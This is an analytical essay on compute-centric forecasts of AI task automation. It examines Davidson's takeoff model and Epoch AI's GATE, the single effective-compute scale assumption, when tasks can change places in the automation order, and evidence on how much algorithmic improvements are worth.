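# Automation forecasts when tasks need more than compute: several inputs, changing task order and the threshold distribution

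## How compute-centric forecasts turn computing power into automation dates

A compute-centric forecast uses the amount of computing power that goes into training artificial intelligence to estimate when AI will be able to do human work. The forecaster splits work into tasks, assigns each task the amount of computing power it requires, and projects how much computing power developers will have in each coming year. The forecast automation date for a task is the year in which the projection passes that task's requirement. Economists use the method to study wages and growth. Researchers who worry about the speed of AI progress use it to estimate how long AI would take to go from doing a noticeable share of work to doing all of it.

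Forecasting AI progress from computing power predates today's AI systems. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the human visual cortex had about 1.6 million times the processing power of computer vision systems. If chip performance doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, closing that gap takes about forty years. In *GATE* (2025), Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues call the resulting prediction of 2016 remarkably accurate. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report estimated how much computing it would take to train a system like the brain. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050, according to *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025). Later compute-centric models build on her estimate.

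### Effective compute

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large body of examples. The arithmetic this takes is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication. Training compute is the number of FLOP a training run uses. Erdil and colleagues estimate that the largest run at the start of 2025 used about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, then a leading AI chip, performs about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP in a year at full speed, so the run would take about 1,700 of these chips a year. Forecasters express numbers of this size in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, where one OOM is a factor of ten.

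Researchers also find ways to get the same result from less arithmetic, for instance through better model designs. Erdil and colleagues cite studies in which the compute needed for a fixed score on a standard test halved every 9 to 16 months. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by a factor for how efficiently current algorithms use it. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) supposes, for illustration, that a FLOP spent with 2025 software does the work of ten FLOP spent with 2020 software. A run of $10^{25}$ physical FLOP in 2025 then counts as $10^{26}$ effective FLOP. Effective compute is always measured relative to a base year, which for Davidson is 2020.

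If effective compute determines what AI can do, each task has a threshold, the amount of effective compute at which AI can perform it. The threshold distribution gives the share of tasks whose thresholds lie at or below each level of effective compute. With this distribution, a forecaster needs only a projection of effective compute to estimate when AI will be able to perform a given share of tasks.

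Moravec pictured this as a landscape of human abilities, where height stands for how hard an ability is for machines and rising water stands for growing AI capacity. Davidson reprints a version with labels such as arithmetic, chess, driving, science and art. The water level is the same everywhere, so the water covers places strictly in order of height, whatever makes it rise.

### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

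In a report that the funder Open Philanthropy published in June 2023, Davidson estimates the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a workflow that a person could do remotely or that the human brain does, so even a plumber's job contains some. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary, but a few one-off successes such as driving could account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

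As a best guess, he puts the 20% mark at $10^{32}$ effective FLOP and the 100% mark at $10^{36}$. The ratio between them is the effective FLOP gap, here 4 OOMs, or a factor of 10,000. He considers a gap of about 1 to 8 OOMs plausible, but describes the evidence for that range as weak.

Part of it only sets a ceiling. Davidson judged that a run of about $10^{27}$ effective FLOP, 300 times the largest of the day, would still fall short of the 20% mark. If full automation takes $10^{36}$, the gap must then be under 9 OOMs. (He also offers a cruder ceiling of 7.5 OOMs, from a run of $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP that developers had already completed, but those numbers leave room for 11.5.)

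Davidson guesses from language models that the gap is about 5 OOMs of training compute. GPT-3 used roughly 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and after playing with both, he thinks two more jumps of that size might carry AI across the gap. A comparison with human brains gives a much smaller estimate. In human data, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points. If one extrapolates "heroically", as he puts it, a brain ten times larger gains some 120 points, enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, or 2 OOMs. The weakness, he notes, is that AI may be far better at some tasks than at others, so quite limited systems could automate a lot of work early and widen the gap.

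If it is awkward to hand AI part of a job, useful partial automation may come only shortly before full automation, which would narrow the gap. But the gap could be wider if the early tasks need only training in which the model thinks for seconds per example, while the late ones need training in which it thinks for a month. A month is more than 5 orders of magnitude longer than ten seconds.

None of this evidence comes from measuring the threshold of an actual economic task. Davidson settles on 4 because a value below 2 fits poorly with how language models improve, and one much above 5 fits poorly with the brain data. The figure is an informed guess about how steeply general ability rises with scale.

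To cross the gap, effective compute has to grow, and Davidson splits it into factors whose growth rates add:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

He expected that once companies and governments "wake up" to the value of AI, world spending on AI compute would double about every three years, FLOP per dollar would double every three years at first and then faster, and software would double about every 2.2 years. Together, these trends add roughly 0.4 OOMs a year. Developers can also put a larger share of the world's AI chips on a single training run, which he counts as a one-off gain of about 1 OOM over the gap. If the gap is 4 OOMs, the other 3 take up most of the roughly eight years needed to cross it.

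The Full Takeoff Model replaces this sum with a simulation. At each time step it

1. multiplies out the effective compute in the largest run;
2. looks up the share of tasks that AI can automate at that level;
3. hands that share of the work in software research, hardware research and the wider economy to AI;
4. calculates how much software, chips and spending grow as a result, and starts the next step from there.

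The growth equations are semi-endogenous, meaning that progress comes from research effort and each further gain is harder to find. Automation feeds back through these equations by raising output. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which by itself doubles output, and plentiful AI labour on the automated half adds more. With best-guess inputs, the simulated crossing takes about 5 years with this feedback and about 12 without it. The crossing without feedback takes longer than in the simple sum because the simulation includes bottlenecks that the sum ignores.

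Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from his ranges. The median time to cross the gap was about 3 years, partly because the draws that passed his consistency checks had a smaller median gap of 3.3 orders of magnitude. The median year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks was 2043.

These dates are outdated. Compute and algorithms both advanced faster than Davidson had expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that the model, once updated for this, gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The update changes only how fast compute and algorithms advance. It doesn't test whether the model assigns tasks the right compute thresholds, or whether a compute threshold is the right way to predict when a task can be automated.

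### GATE's automation function

Davidson's best guess names two points on the threshold distribution. Erdil and colleagues, at the research institute Epoch AI, wrote down an explicit formula for the whole curve in GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. It has three parameters: $f_{init}$, the share of tasks already automated at the start; $T$, the effective compute needed for full automation; and $\Delta$, the FLOP gap in OOMs. For effective compute $C$, the automated share is

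$$f(C) = \begin{cases} f_{init} & \text{if } C \le T/10^{\Delta} \\[4pt] f_{init} + (1 - f_{init})\,\dfrac{\log_{10} C - \log_{10}(T/10^{\Delta})}{\Delta} & \text{if } T/10^{\Delta} < C \le T \\[4pt] 1 & \text{if } C > T \end{cases}$$

Automation begins when effective compute, $C$, reaches $T/10^{\Delta}$. From there up to $T$, every tenfold increase in $C$ automates the same additional share of tasks. $C$ is training compute with an allowance for the extra capability a model gains from more compute when it runs.

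Take $T = 10^{36}$, a gap of 4 and almost nothing automated at the start. The curve begins to climb at $10^{32}$. At $10^{34}$ effective compute has covered 2 of the 4 OOMs, so AI can perform about half of all tasks. Each OOM adds 25 percentage points and each doubling about 7.5. The starting share shifts the middle of the curve:

| Effective compute | Nothing automated at start | 10% at start | 20% at start |
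|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{32}$ | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| $10^{33}$ | 25% | 32.5% | 40% |
| $10^{34}$ | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| $10^{35}$ | 75% | 77.5% | 80% |
| $10^{36}$ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column matches both of Davidson's points. Converting compute levels into dates requires a growth rate. If effective compute is $10^{32}$ today and grows by half an order of magnitude a year, it reaches $10^{34}$ in four years and $10^{36}$ in eight.

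Erdil and colleagues chose a straight line on a logarithmic scale for tractability and note that the model would work with any other curve. Their defaults differ from the worked example. They set $T = 10^{36.5}$, start with 10% of tasks automated, and set the gap to 55% of the distance between the largest existing run and $T$, or just under 6 OOMs.

The value of $T$ comes from Cotra's 2020 report, but GATE sets its software factor to 1 at the start of 2025, and the justification for $T$ mentions no conversion between the two. If algorithms halved the compute needed each year in between, the same requirement in 2025 units would be about 30 times lower, or 1.5 OOMs. Anyone who copies thresholds from one model into another faces the same problem.

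Davidson's simulation uses rules of thumb for how fast investment grows, while in GATE an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips and research to maximise welfare over time. With its median parameters, GATE reaches artificial general intelligence in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. In its documentation, Epoch AI says such outputs are conditional forecasts and not its own view of the future.

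### The single-scale assumption

Both models use effective compute $E$, the product of physical compute and the software factor. They assume that each task $i$ has a threshold $\theta_i$ such that AI can perform the task exactly when $E \ge \theta_i$. We call this the single-scale assumption.

The compute-threshold assumption implies that some finite amount of compute would be enough for any task, and that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by the same factor for every task. Suppose that drafting contracts has a threshold of $10^{33}$ and diagnosing machine faults has one of $10^{34}$. A new method that cuts the compute needed for diagnosis a hundredfold and does nothing for contracts would lower the diagnosis threshold to $10^{32}$, so diagnosis would be automated first. The assumption rules out such a method, because a single software factor cannot represent it.

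The order in which tasks are automated is therefore fixed in advance. More money, better chips or better algorithms bring the dates forward without changing the order. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that economic incentives affect the timing of automation in GATE but not its order. Davidson gives research and development tasks somewhat lower thresholds than the rest of the economy, but measures them on the same scale.

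The assumption makes forecasting much simpler, because a forecaster only needs to know how many tasks have thresholds below each level of compute, not which tasks they are.

The argument for compute-centric forecasting comes mostly from scaling laws, formulas that have worked very well at predicting a model's performance from a few quantities, such as its size and the amount of text it trains on. Erdil and colleagues cite these laws, along with the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods that exploit computation have beaten hand-built expertise over seventy years of AI research. They conclude that few factors rival compute, adjusted for software, in predicting AI progress at scale. This is good evidence that performance rises with compute, but weaker evidence that one software factor fits every task, because a scaling law can hold on every task even if the exchange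 rate between compute and algorithms differs from task to task.

### What the builders leave out

Davidson acknowledges the limits of his framework, which assumes that experts in 2020 could have trained AI to perform all cognitive tasks if they had had enough compute and two to five years to experiment with it. In the framework, algorithmic progress since then only reduces the compute required, and full automation comes from scaling up and improving the current approach to machine learning, without a new paradigm.

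He also leaves out data and environments, meaning the examples a model learns from and the simulated or real settings in which it can practise. Takeoff could be slower than he calculates if these take a long time to accumulate, or faster if they come quickly. He suggests that a fuller framework, which he did not build, might define a "FLOP-data gap" that developers could cross with better data and environments or with more compute. Parts of his model would still apply, since investment and automation could also speed up data production, but he notes that the supply of high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years as compute was. His personal forecast makes takeoff about 30% longer than his simulations do, partly to account for tasks they leave out, such as gathering data.

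In the GATE paper, Erdil and colleagues write that reducing all algorithmic progress to one dimension hides the difference between improvements that reduce the compute needed for existing abilities and breakthroughs that open new ones. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, sharply reduces the compute needed but does little to extend what the best systems can do. An improvement's value can also depend on scale. For example, it might save a factor of two in a tiny model and a factor of ten in an enormous one. Some training steps must happen one after another, so extra chips don't speed them up. Erdil and colleagues conclude that automation thresholds could be reached earlier or later than their index implies.

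GATE's developers say that leaving out the availability, cost and quality of data could make the model's timelines too optimistic, especially for tasks that depend on physical experiments or on acting in the real world, where data are expensive to collect. The model's tasks differ only in complexity, with no distinction between manual and cognitive work. As Epoch AI explains in its announcement *GATE* (2025), this means that in the model any task becomes automatable once enough compute and innovation accumulate, and disembodied AI can replace human labour perfectly, without robots.

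### Which other models keep the assumption

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use the same construction to study wages. They order tasks by computational complexity and write $\Phi(i)$ for the share of tasks with complexity $i$ or less. Machines can do every task with complexity below an automation index $I$, which grows exponentially over time, and only people can do the rest. $\Phi$ is a threshold distribution, but in their preferred reading complexity means the compute needed to carry out a task, whereas Davidson counts the compute needed to train a system that can do the task.

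In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, whether and when full automation arrives depends on how task complexity is distributed. If the tail of hard tasks thins out as a power law, so that the share above complexity $i$ is $i^{-k}$, and the index grows at rate $g$, the share left to people after $t$ years is proportional to $e^{-kgt}$. This share shrinks by a constant fraction each year and never reaches zero. If instead no task exceeds some maximum complexity, full automation arrives on a definite date, which their chosen distributions put at twenty years in one scenario and five in another. Their baseline model keeps the single-scale assumption, while an extension treats cognitive and physical tasks separately.

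The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 focuses on the automation of AI research. It has no detailed threshold distribution for the whole economy, and its makers describe its milestones for general ability as very rough. It still places its milestones on a scale of effective compute. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of an AI project. To estimate how much effective compute this requires, the forecasters extrapolate measurements of the length of coding task that AI can complete, made by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They regard these measurements as better evidence than comparisons with the brain. The model also tracks research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Coding and research taste both improve with effective compute, and either can be ahead of the other depending on the model's settings.

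The AI Futures Model includes data only implicitly, by treating progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of its makers, thinks that modelling data explicitly would probably lengthen timelines a little, which is one reason he moved his own median from late 2030, the model's output, to mid-2032. None of the 33 parameters that METR counts in the model, in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), lets data progress separately from algorithms.

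## Writing down what a task needs when it needs more than compute

A forecaster who wants to model progress in data separately from progress in algorithms has to replace each task's compute threshold with a fuller description of what the task needs. The inputs are physical training compute, data, algorithms and the training paradigm, which is the general method developers use to train a model, such as next-word prediction or reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Runtime compute, which a trained model uses while working on a task, may also belong on the list.

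If we consider only compute and data, we can plot them in OOMs on the two axes of a chart, so that each point is a combination of the two. A task's automation region is the set of combinations sufficient to automate it. The input path shows how the two inputs grow over time in a given scenario. The task becomes automatable on the date when the path enters its region.

A threshold on effective compute is a special case. With compute and algorithms on the axes, both on log scales, the edge of the region is a straight line at 45 degrees, because one OOM of better algorithms always makes up for one OOM less compute. In Davidson's model and in GATE, the edge has that slope for every task, and tasks differ only in how far out it lies.

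### The form of the requirement

The simplest alternative is to give each input its own minimum and require all of them. If inputs never shrink, a minimum stays met once the path has passed it, so the task's date is the latest of the separate crossing dates:

$$T_i = \max(T_i^{\text{compute}},\, T_i^{\text{data}},\, T_i^{\text{algorithms}})$$

If compute passes its minimum in 2028, algorithms in 2027 and data in 2033, the automation date is 2033, and doubling the compute budget doesn't change that. A forecast based on compute alone gives only the earliest possible date.

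Inputs may also substitute for one another. With every quantity in OOMs above today's level, a task might need

compute + 0.5 × data ≥ 4

so that one OOM of data saves half an OOM of compute. If compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year and data by 0.2, the left side grows by 0.6 a year and the task falls after 6.7 years. If data stop growing altogether, it falls after 8. Under the all-required form, data that stopped short of their minimum would postpone the task for ever. A forecaster can test which form fits by asking whether ten times more compute, with no more data, would bring AI any closer to doing the task. The answer may be "up to a point", and economists have standard formulas for that middle ground, in which substitution gets harder the further one pushes it.

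Developers either have a training paradigm or they don't, and each paradigm has its own requirements for the other inputs. Suppose a task would take $10^{33}$ effective FLOP with reinforcement learning in realistic simulations and $10^{38}$ with next-word prediction. If developers work out how to do the reinforcement learning in 2030, and compute passes $10^{33}$ in 2028 and $10^{38}$ in 2040, the task's date is 2030. For each paradigm, the forecaster takes the later of the date it arrives and the date compute passes its requirement. The task's date is the earliest of these.

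### When one scale is enough

A set of regions is nested if, for any two of them, one fits inside the other. A single scale is possible exactly when the regions are nested.

We number the tasks 1 to $n$ so that each region contains the next, and score each combination of inputs by the number of regions it lies in. A combination inside region $k$ also lies inside regions 1 to $k-1$, so its score is at least $k$. A combination outside region $k$ is also outside every later region, so its score is at most $k-1$. AI can therefore perform task $k$ exactly when the score is at least $k$, so the score is a single scale on which task $k$ has threshold $k$.

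Conversely, if a single scale exists, any combination of inputs that reaches the higher of two thresholds also reaches the lower one. The harder task's region therefore lies inside the easier task's, so the regions are nested.

The proof shows that some scale exists, but that scale need not be effective compute. Suppose one task needs 1 OOM more compute and 1 OOM more data than developers have today, and another needs 3 OOMs more of each. The regions nest, so the easier task can always be automated first. But if data don't grow, no amount of compute makes either task automatable, so a projection of compute gets the order right but can get the dates badly wrong. If the harder task instead needs 3 OOMs more compute and no extra data, neither region contains the other, and even the order depends on the input path.

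For requirements that allow substitution and have smooth edges, there is a test that looks only at exchange rates. The exchange rate at a point on the edge is the number of OOMs of compute that a little more algorithmic progress saves, per OOM of that progress. Suppose that at every combination of inputs the rate is the same for all tasks, though it may differ from one combination to another. Then:

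1. The exchange rate fixes the slope of a task's edge at each point.
2. If two tasks' edges meet at some point, they have the same slope there. Follow both for a tiny step and they arrive together at a new point, where the slopes agree again. The two edges are the same line throughout.
3. Two edges that differ anywhere therefore never meet. If each runs right across the chart, one lies wholly beyond the other.
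4. The region of the task with the farther edge fits inside the other region, so the regions are nested.

When two edges meet at different slopes they cross, and beyond the crossing the tasks have changed places.

### Leontief's theorem

Economists found this condition in the 1940s while asking when several inputs can be treated as one. Leontief (1947), in *Introduction to a Theory of the Internal Structure of Functional Relationships*, and Masazo Sono worked on the question independently. For a factory's machines and buildings to be combined into "capital", the rate at which machines substitute for buildings must not depend on the number of workers, according to the encyclopedia entry *Separability*. Steven Goldman and Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1964 that a condition of this kind is necessary and sufficient for writing output in terms of such aggregates.

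To apply this to automation, write AI's performance as a function $F(C, A, i)$ of compute, algorithms and the task, and let the task take the place of the workers. The theorem then says that

$$F(C, A, i) = H(G(C, A),\, i)$$

holds for some single index $G$ exactly when the exchange rate between compute and algorithms is the same for every task. This application is an inference. Leontief's theorem concerns functions of continuous quantities, whereas a task is a label, which is why the argument about edges above does the work for a list of separate tasks.

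Exchange rates are unlikely to match exactly, so it matters how much a small mismatch distorts the index. Fisher (1969), in *Approximate Aggregation and the Leontief Conditions*, found that even an approximate aggregate needs Leontief's conditions to hold approximately, unless the functions become more and more irregular as the approximation improves. So a forecaster who wants only a rough scale still has to meet the conditions approximately. Felipe and Fisher (2003), in *Aggregation in Production Functions*, call the aggregation problems in economics "insurmountable". Their conclusion is about production in whole economies and doesn't automatically apply to AI, since nobody can tell from theory how much exchange rates differ between AI tasks.

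Economists often assume the condition holds because they lack data on some input, according to *Separability*. Many studies of how capital substitutes for labour left out energy and materials on this basis. Compute-centric forecasts leave out training data in much the same way, because compute is the input with good measurements.

### Two tasks that change places

With straight edges, simple algebra gives the point at which two tasks swap. Let $c$ be compute and $a$ algorithmic progress, both in OOMs above a base year. Task $i$ needs

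$$c + s_i\, a \ge \tau_i$$

where $\tau_i$ is the compute it would need with base-year algorithms and $s_i$ is the number of OOMs of compute that one OOM of algorithmic progress saves on it. In a single-scale model $s_i$ is 1 for every task. Task $i$ needs compute of $\tau_i - s_i a$ and task $j$ needs $\tau_j - s_j a$. Setting the two equal gives the swap formula:

$$a^* = \frac{\tau_j - \tau_i}{s_j - s_i}$$

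Let task $i$ have $\tau = 3$ and $s = 0.5$, and task $j$ have $\tau = 5$ and $s = 1.5$. They swap after $(5-3)/(1.5-0.5) = 2$ OOMs of algorithmic progress:

| Algorithmic progress (OOMs) | Compute task $i$ needs (OOMs) | Compute task $j$ needs (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With base-year algorithms, task $j$ needs 100 times as much compute as task $i$. After 3 OOMs of progress, task $j$ needs a tenth as much as task $i$.

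The order in which tasks are automated depends on how fast each input grows. If compute grows by 1 OOM a year and algorithms by 0.25, task $i$ is automated after 2.7 years and task $j$ after 3.6. If the growth rates are swapped, task $j$ is automated after 2.9 years and task $i$ after 4. These scenarios look the same in a model with a single software factor, because effective compute grows by 1.25 OOMs a year in both. Calibrating such a model on the compute-heavy scenario would give thresholds of 3.3 OOMs for task $i$ and 4.5 for task $j$, while calibrating it on the algorithm-heavy scenario would give 5 and 3.6.

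A steeper $s$ doesn't always cause a swap. If the task that starts out harder also benefits less from algorithms, $a^*$ is negative, so the swap could only have happened with worse algorithms than those of the base year. If $a^*$ is 12 OOMs, both tasks will probably have become automatable long before then. In the example, the edges meet at 2 OOMs of each input, so any path that reaches 2 OOMs of compute before 2 OOMs of algorithmic progress enters task $i$'s region first. Data can be a third term, with its own exchange rate for each task. The swap then happens along a line of combinations of algorithms and data.

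### Training compute and runtime compute

A model can have two inputs and still keep one scale. In *GATE*, Erdil and colleagues let a developer make up for a smaller training run by spending more compute each time the model runs, for instance by having it reason for longer or produce many candidate answers and pick the best. They define capability as

$$C_{T+\iota} = C_T \times \iota^{1/m}$$

where $C_T$ is the effective compute of the largest training run, $\iota$ is the runtime multiplier, and $m$ is the number of OOMs of runtime that replace one OOM of training. In their example the training run is $10^{30}$ FLOP, the model can use 100 times the usual runtime, and $m$ is 2. Capability is then $10^{30} \times 100^{1/2} = 10^{31}$.

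In OOMs, a task with threshold $10^{\theta}$ needs $c + r/m \ge \theta$, where $r$ is the extra runtime. This is the requirement from the swap formula, with runtime in place of algorithms and $1/m$ in place of $s_i$. Because $m$ is the same for every task, all the edges are parallel and no two tasks swap order.

Runtime compute can substitute for training compute only up to a maximum multiplier, beyond which no amount of runtime makes up for a model that is too small. Erdil and colleagues cite an estimate from Villalobos and Atkinson's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) that one technique can shift at most about 1 to 2 orders of magnitude of compute between training and runtime, and that combinations rarely exceed a few.

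Extra runtime compute also costs money on every use. For a task whose threshold is above the largest training run, *GATE* multiplies the minimum runtime compute by (threshold ÷ training run)$^m$. With $m = 2$, a task with a threshold of $10^{31}$, done by a model trained on $10^{30}$, needs $10^2 = 100$ times the minimum. The same chips then supply a hundredth as many "digital workers", the model's unit for AI labour, and people may keep doing the task until a larger training run removes the need for extra runtime compute.

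Suppose $m$ differs by task, within the range of 1 to 2 that Erdil and colleagues consider realistic. Task A has a threshold of $10^{31}$ and $m = 1$. Task B has a threshold of $10^{30.5}$ and $m = 2$. With no extra runtime, B is automated first. With 100 times the usual runtime, A needs a training run of only $10^{29}$ and B needs $10^{29.5}$, so A is automated first. By the swap formula, the order changes at $0.5/(1 - 0.5) = 1$ OOM of extra runtime, or ten times the usual runtime.

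### Whether the exchange rate varies by task

Direct measurements of $m$ tend to come from a single test. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* is a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. It uses GPQA-diamond, a set of hard science questions. A model trained with a tenth of a larger model's compute took 1.6 million tokens (word fragments) to match the score that the larger model reached with 111,300. MIRI gives the difference as 1.4 OOMs, but the two token counts differ by about 1.2.

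However, a larger model uses more compute per token. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that the standard recipe scales a model's parameters and its training data by the same factor, so ten times the training compute also raises the compute for running the model by about half an OOM. If MIRI's two models follow that recipe, the smaller one's penalty is only about 0.7 OOMs when measured in compute, which is below GATE's range for $m$. Because a bigger training run also raises the compute needed for every answer, a forecaster can't project training and runtime compute independently.

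*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) plots the trade-off between training compute and runtime compute as a curve. It tested snapshots of one model, OLMo-2-32B, from different stages of training on adversarial maths questions, adding the word "Wait" to their answers to make them reason for longer. Snapshots with more training needed less runtime compute to get a given number of questions right. This confirms that the two inputs substitute for each other, but a single set of maths questions can't show whether the rate of substitution differs between maths and other tasks, such as legal drafting.

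The benefit of extra runtime compute probably varies by task. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists different runtime techniques for different systems. Language models can reason step by step, browse the web or make repeated attempts, while game-playing programs can play out more possible moves. Erdil and colleagues say that combining several attempts helps most when a computer can check the answers. Writing code that has to pass automatic tests should therefore gain more from extra runtime compute than giving advice on business strategy, where a wrong answer may look as good as a right one.

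Theoretical work also suggests that the relative value of runtime and training compute varies. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which a system generates many candidate answers and a scoring model selects one. In this setting, adding runtime compute helps more than adding training compute when the scoring model is good and the task is easy enough, and the advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

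If exchange rates varied only with difficulty, though, the order of tasks might well stay the same. Harder tasks would have both a higher threshold and a higher $m$, and the swap formula gives a negative answer in that case. The gap between tasks would still change. If an easy task has a threshold of $10^{32}$ and $m = 1$, and a hard one has $10^{36}$ and $m = 2$, then with 100 times the runtime they need training runs of $10^{30}$ and $10^{35}$, so the gap grows from 4 OOMs to 5. Differences in how easily a computer can check the answers are a likelier cause of reordering, because some very hard problems have answers that are easy to check.

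The rate may also change as training proceeds. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyzes a linear model in which the gain from repeated attempts depends on how much training came before. While that gain is rising, extra training is worth more than a fixed rate implies. This contradicts GATE's constant $m$, but it doesn't necessarily rule out a single scale, because the rate can change with training and still be the same for every task at each point in training.

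Training compute may also need more than one number to describe it. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) examines how a developer who knows the runtime budget should divide training compute between a larger model and more training text. The best division depends on that budget under both of the paper's estimation methods. The ranking of two models trained with equal compute can therefore change when they get repeated attempts at each problem.

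Measuring $m$ across tasks also requires separating it from task length. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, which uses made-up data for illustration, a task twice as long costs about twice as much, for people and for AI, up to a point. Beyond that point, an AI's performance levels off and it needs more and more compute for each further improvement. Only this additional compute substitutes for training. *GATE* separates the two by giving each task a minimum amount of runtime compute that rises with its complexity, and applying the penalty for an undersized model on top of that minimum.

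### Two meanings of "non-monotone"

A forecaster might call automation "non-monotone" because the order of tasks changes, or because a task that AI has taken over goes back to people. The swap formula supports only the claim about order. In the example above, better algorithms reduce the compute that both tasks need. As long as more of an input never hurts and no input shrinks, a path that enters a task's region stays inside it, so the share of tasks that AI can perform never falls along that path.

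AI can lose a task only if an input shrinks or the requirement grows. In GATE, the training input can't shrink, because the compute used in the largest run so far never falls and the trained model remains available. Chips do wear out or become obsolete, at about 30% a year in the estimate that Erdil and colleagues use. If the imaginary planner stopped buying chips, the number of digital workers would fall, but AI could still do the same tasks.

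Davidson uses a stricter definition, under which AI could "readily automate" a task only if there is also enough compute to replace everyone who does it. This implies, though he doesn't put it this way, that a task could stop meeting the definition. Suppose a million people do a task and replacing each of them takes one H100 chip. If the owners of those million chips move half of them to better-paid work, AI can no longer "readily automate" the task, even though the model is as capable as before. A forecast that includes runtime compute as an input should therefore specify whether its dates mark when AI can do a task or when there are enough chips to do all of it.

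## Testing whether one effective-compute scale fits the evidence

Two kinds of measurement can help test the single-scale assumption. Training experiments can show whether an algorithmic improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale and on every task. Test results for many AI models on many tasks can show whether the order of difficulty is the same for every model.

### Does an improvement save the same factor everywhere?

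The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If a new design needs $10^{20}$ FLOP to match what the old one did with $3 \times 10^{20}$, its gain is 3, or about half an order of magnitude. The software factors in Davidson's model and in GATE are in effect running products of such gains. This works only if each gain is the same for training runs of every size.

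In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single compute multiplier can describe the gain from a better algorithm. If the old algorithm uses compute $C$, the new one matches it with $C/f(C)$. The multiplier is the same at every scale only if $f$ is constant; otherwise it depends on the amount of compute at which the algorithms are compared.

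In 2024, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others used hundreds of published language models to estimate that training efficiency improved 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. To explain this estimate, Gundlach and colleagues built a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They swapped its components one at a time and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss on web text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

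Most of the components had little effect. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, gained 87%. A better optimiser, the rule for updating parameters, gained 67%, and a newer way of encoding word positions gained 44%. A newer activation function gained 17%, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

The tested changes, including the switch from the older LSTM design to Transformers, together came to 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for changes they had not tested, namely better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network runs on each token. That brought the total to about 76×, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

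The 7.9× gain fits poorly with a software factor, because multiplying the separately measured gains predicts 21.7×. A forecaster who adds up the separate gains in OOMs would get 1.3 OOMs when the true figure is 0.9. Separate measurements also overpredicted the loss of efficiency when the researchers put four older components back into the Transformer at once. They predicted a 3.55× loss, and the actual loss was 1.33×. The researchers compare this to fitting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because nothing else in the car suits the engine.

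To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, none above 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each design:

$$\text{loss} - 1.9 = A \times C^{-\alpha}$$

The 1.9 is the estimated lowest loss any model can reach on this text, because language is partly unpredictable. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer improves faster as compute grows. At a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At a lower loss of 4.4 it needs 29 times as much, and at the compute levels of 2017 it needs about 77 times as much.

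Given these exponents, to match an LSTM trained with compute $C$, a Transformer needs compute proportional to $C^{0.067/0.093} = C^{0.72}$. Its advantage therefore grows as $C^{0.28}$, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

The smaller improvements behave like constant multipliers, at least in small models. Restoring the four older components changed the Transformer's exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089, and swapping the optimiser also had little effect on it. The assumption of a constant multiplier fails for the replacement of the LSTM, the largest improvement on the list.

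Gundlach and colleagues found another gain that depends on scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI published a recipe for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed, in work known as Chinchilla, that the recipe used too little text. The gain from correcting it grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it reaches 3.7× at 2023 budgets, assuming that developers had been following the older recipe, which is unclear for many models.

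When extended to a 2023 budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the measured and calculated gains multiply to 3,360×. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this gain on a log scale. For a run of $10^{16}$ FLOP, the same decade of progress gives only about 20×. A forecaster who used one software factor for both runs would be wrong by more than an order of magnitude for at least one of them.

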